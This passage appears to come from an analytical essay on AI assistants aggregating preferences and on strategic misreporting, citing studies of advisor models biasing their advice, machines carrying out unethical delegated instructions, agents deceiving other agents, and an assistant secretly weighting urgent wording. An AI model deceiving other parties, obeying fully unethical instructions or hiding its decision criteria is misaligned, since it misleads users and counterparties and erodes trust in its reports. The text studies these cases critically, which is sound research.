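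In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models advised a receiver whose interests differed from theirs. By default, they stated the true value plus their own bias, which a receiver who knew the bias could subtract. Theory predicts that such an advisor will give deliberately vague answers. When told how many categories to use, the strongest reasoning model worked out the predicted answer exactly in 84% to 99% of messages. Vagueness usually hurt the advisor in this experiment, whereas exaggerating an importance rating benefits the agent who does it. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would lead a strategic agent to exaggerate more.

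A more direct test would give a model a ballot and see whether it lies when lying would improve the result for its voter. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, with 600 small elections under five voting rules. A program tries every possible ballot in each election to find those that would improve the voter's result. The instructions to the model vary, for example by asking for a sincere vote or a strategic one. The paper reports baselines but no scores for language models, so it does not show how often they would find a lie that helps their voter.

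Users may also want their agents to lie. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples instead of specifying each action. The machines were also much more willing than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. A user who tells an agent "Get me the best meeting time" is giving it a general goal without having to ask for a lie.

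Developers have their own reasons to make agents withhold information. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. The paper proposes training agents to control what they reveal to other parties. Keeping a budget secret is different from inventing one, but an agent that only protects its user's interests has no reason to volunteer that the user has only a weak preference.

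A rule for honest agents would need a definition of deception that does not depend on what the agent intends. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies two agents competing for the same task on behalf of their own users, counts an agent as attempting to deceive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false. Under that definition, an agent that rated every issue 10 for an indifferent user would be deceptive. Developers could train agents not to do this, and the importance ratings might then be accurate. But users could still misreport their preferences to their agents or switch to less scrupulous agents, so users would need a reason to be honest too.

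### Inferring intensity instead of asking

By the revelation principle, inferring how much people care instead of asking them does not prevent exaggeration if they know which signals count and can change them without giving anything up. The assistant might infer it from the wording of a message, the number of reminders a user sends or how long they spend on a page. A user who would have exaggerated by reporting a 10 can instead write "this is extremely important to me".

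People adapt to systems that learn from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about a recommendation algorithm and whether they expected personalised recommendations. About 47% of participants clearly described adapting their behaviour to algorithms outside the laboratory, 28% said they did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. These people wanted better recommendations for themselves, and they would have at least as much reason to adapt when competing with others over a shared decision.

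A signal that takes effort to send can reveal who cares more. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who try to steer an algorithm that learns from their behaviour. Steering becomes much easier when they can put in effort that brings no direct reward. In the meeting example, the assistant could count only people who fill in a tedious form, which those who hardly mind would not bother to do. The effort works like a payment because the form takes no more effort for people with a larger stake in the meeting. Requiring effort also favours people with time to spare, as requiring money favours the rich, and it stops working if a personal agent can fill in the form in a second.

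An AI can also elicit truthful reports without payments if it can check them later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers drivers who report how likely a road is to be congested and may exaggerate to gain influence. The platform later checks the reports against road sensors and gives more weight to accurate drivers. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by reporting honestly, and that the average loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver approaches zero over time. Taking the median report does not bring this loss to zero, because it never gives the most accurate driver full weight.

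The assistant has no way to measure afterwards how much somebody cared about a meeting. It can check related facts, such as whether a person works on Mondays or has a long journey. But it must then judge how much those facts matter, and it can't give any weight to reasons that people keep private.

An assistant could also keep secret that it gives weight to urgent wording. People who do not know this have no reason to fake urgency, so their messages may be informative. But the assistant would be using their words for a purpose they did not know about, and people who write calmly would lose influence without a chance to object. If a user asked how it made the decision, it would have to reveal the secret, refuse to answer or lie. Anyone who discovered the secret would also have an advantage over everyone who had not.

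### What the theorems exclude and which options remain

If the six premises hold, no AI system can reliably give people more influence because they report caring more. This is true whether the report is a rating, a paragraph, a set of comparisons or a message from an agent. A more capable model might detect more inconsistent or implausible reports, but two people with the same ranking of all lotteries can still send it identical messages.

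The theorems are consistent with some people reporting honestly, and a small group of colleagues may well do so with a shared assistant. An AI can still learn about intensity from people with nothing to gain, such as labellers who judge for a developer. It can also use within-person intensity if it chooses by a lottery that sometimes overrides a unanimous favourite. The remaining options require either dropping a premise of the theorems or no longer relying on reported intensity.

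| Option | What it gives up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give each user a separate answer | One shared outcome | Cannot settle a joint decision |
| Ask only yes-or-no questions | Three or more outcomes | Majority voting ignores intensity |
| Keep the signal secret | People can learn that reports count | Misleads users and may not stay secret |
| Charge for influence in money or effort | Nobody pays | Favours people with money or time |
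| Vote separately on each feature or query | Any preference may occur | Ignores intensity and needs separable choices |
| Give everyone a vote budget for many decisions | Any preference may occur, and usually honesty is always best | Cannot show who cares more overall |
| Fix weights in advance from expected stakes | Use of reported intensity | Somebody has to set the weights |
| Use facts that the system can check | Use of reported intensity | Misses private reasons for caring |

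Most of these options do not help a group learn which of its members care more about a particular decision. Charges can reveal this, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to apply payments like Clarke's to training language models. It also describes methods that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, which can reward honesty where no one can check the truth directly. Such a payment would have to outweigh what a person could gain by steering the model, and the developer does not know how much that is.
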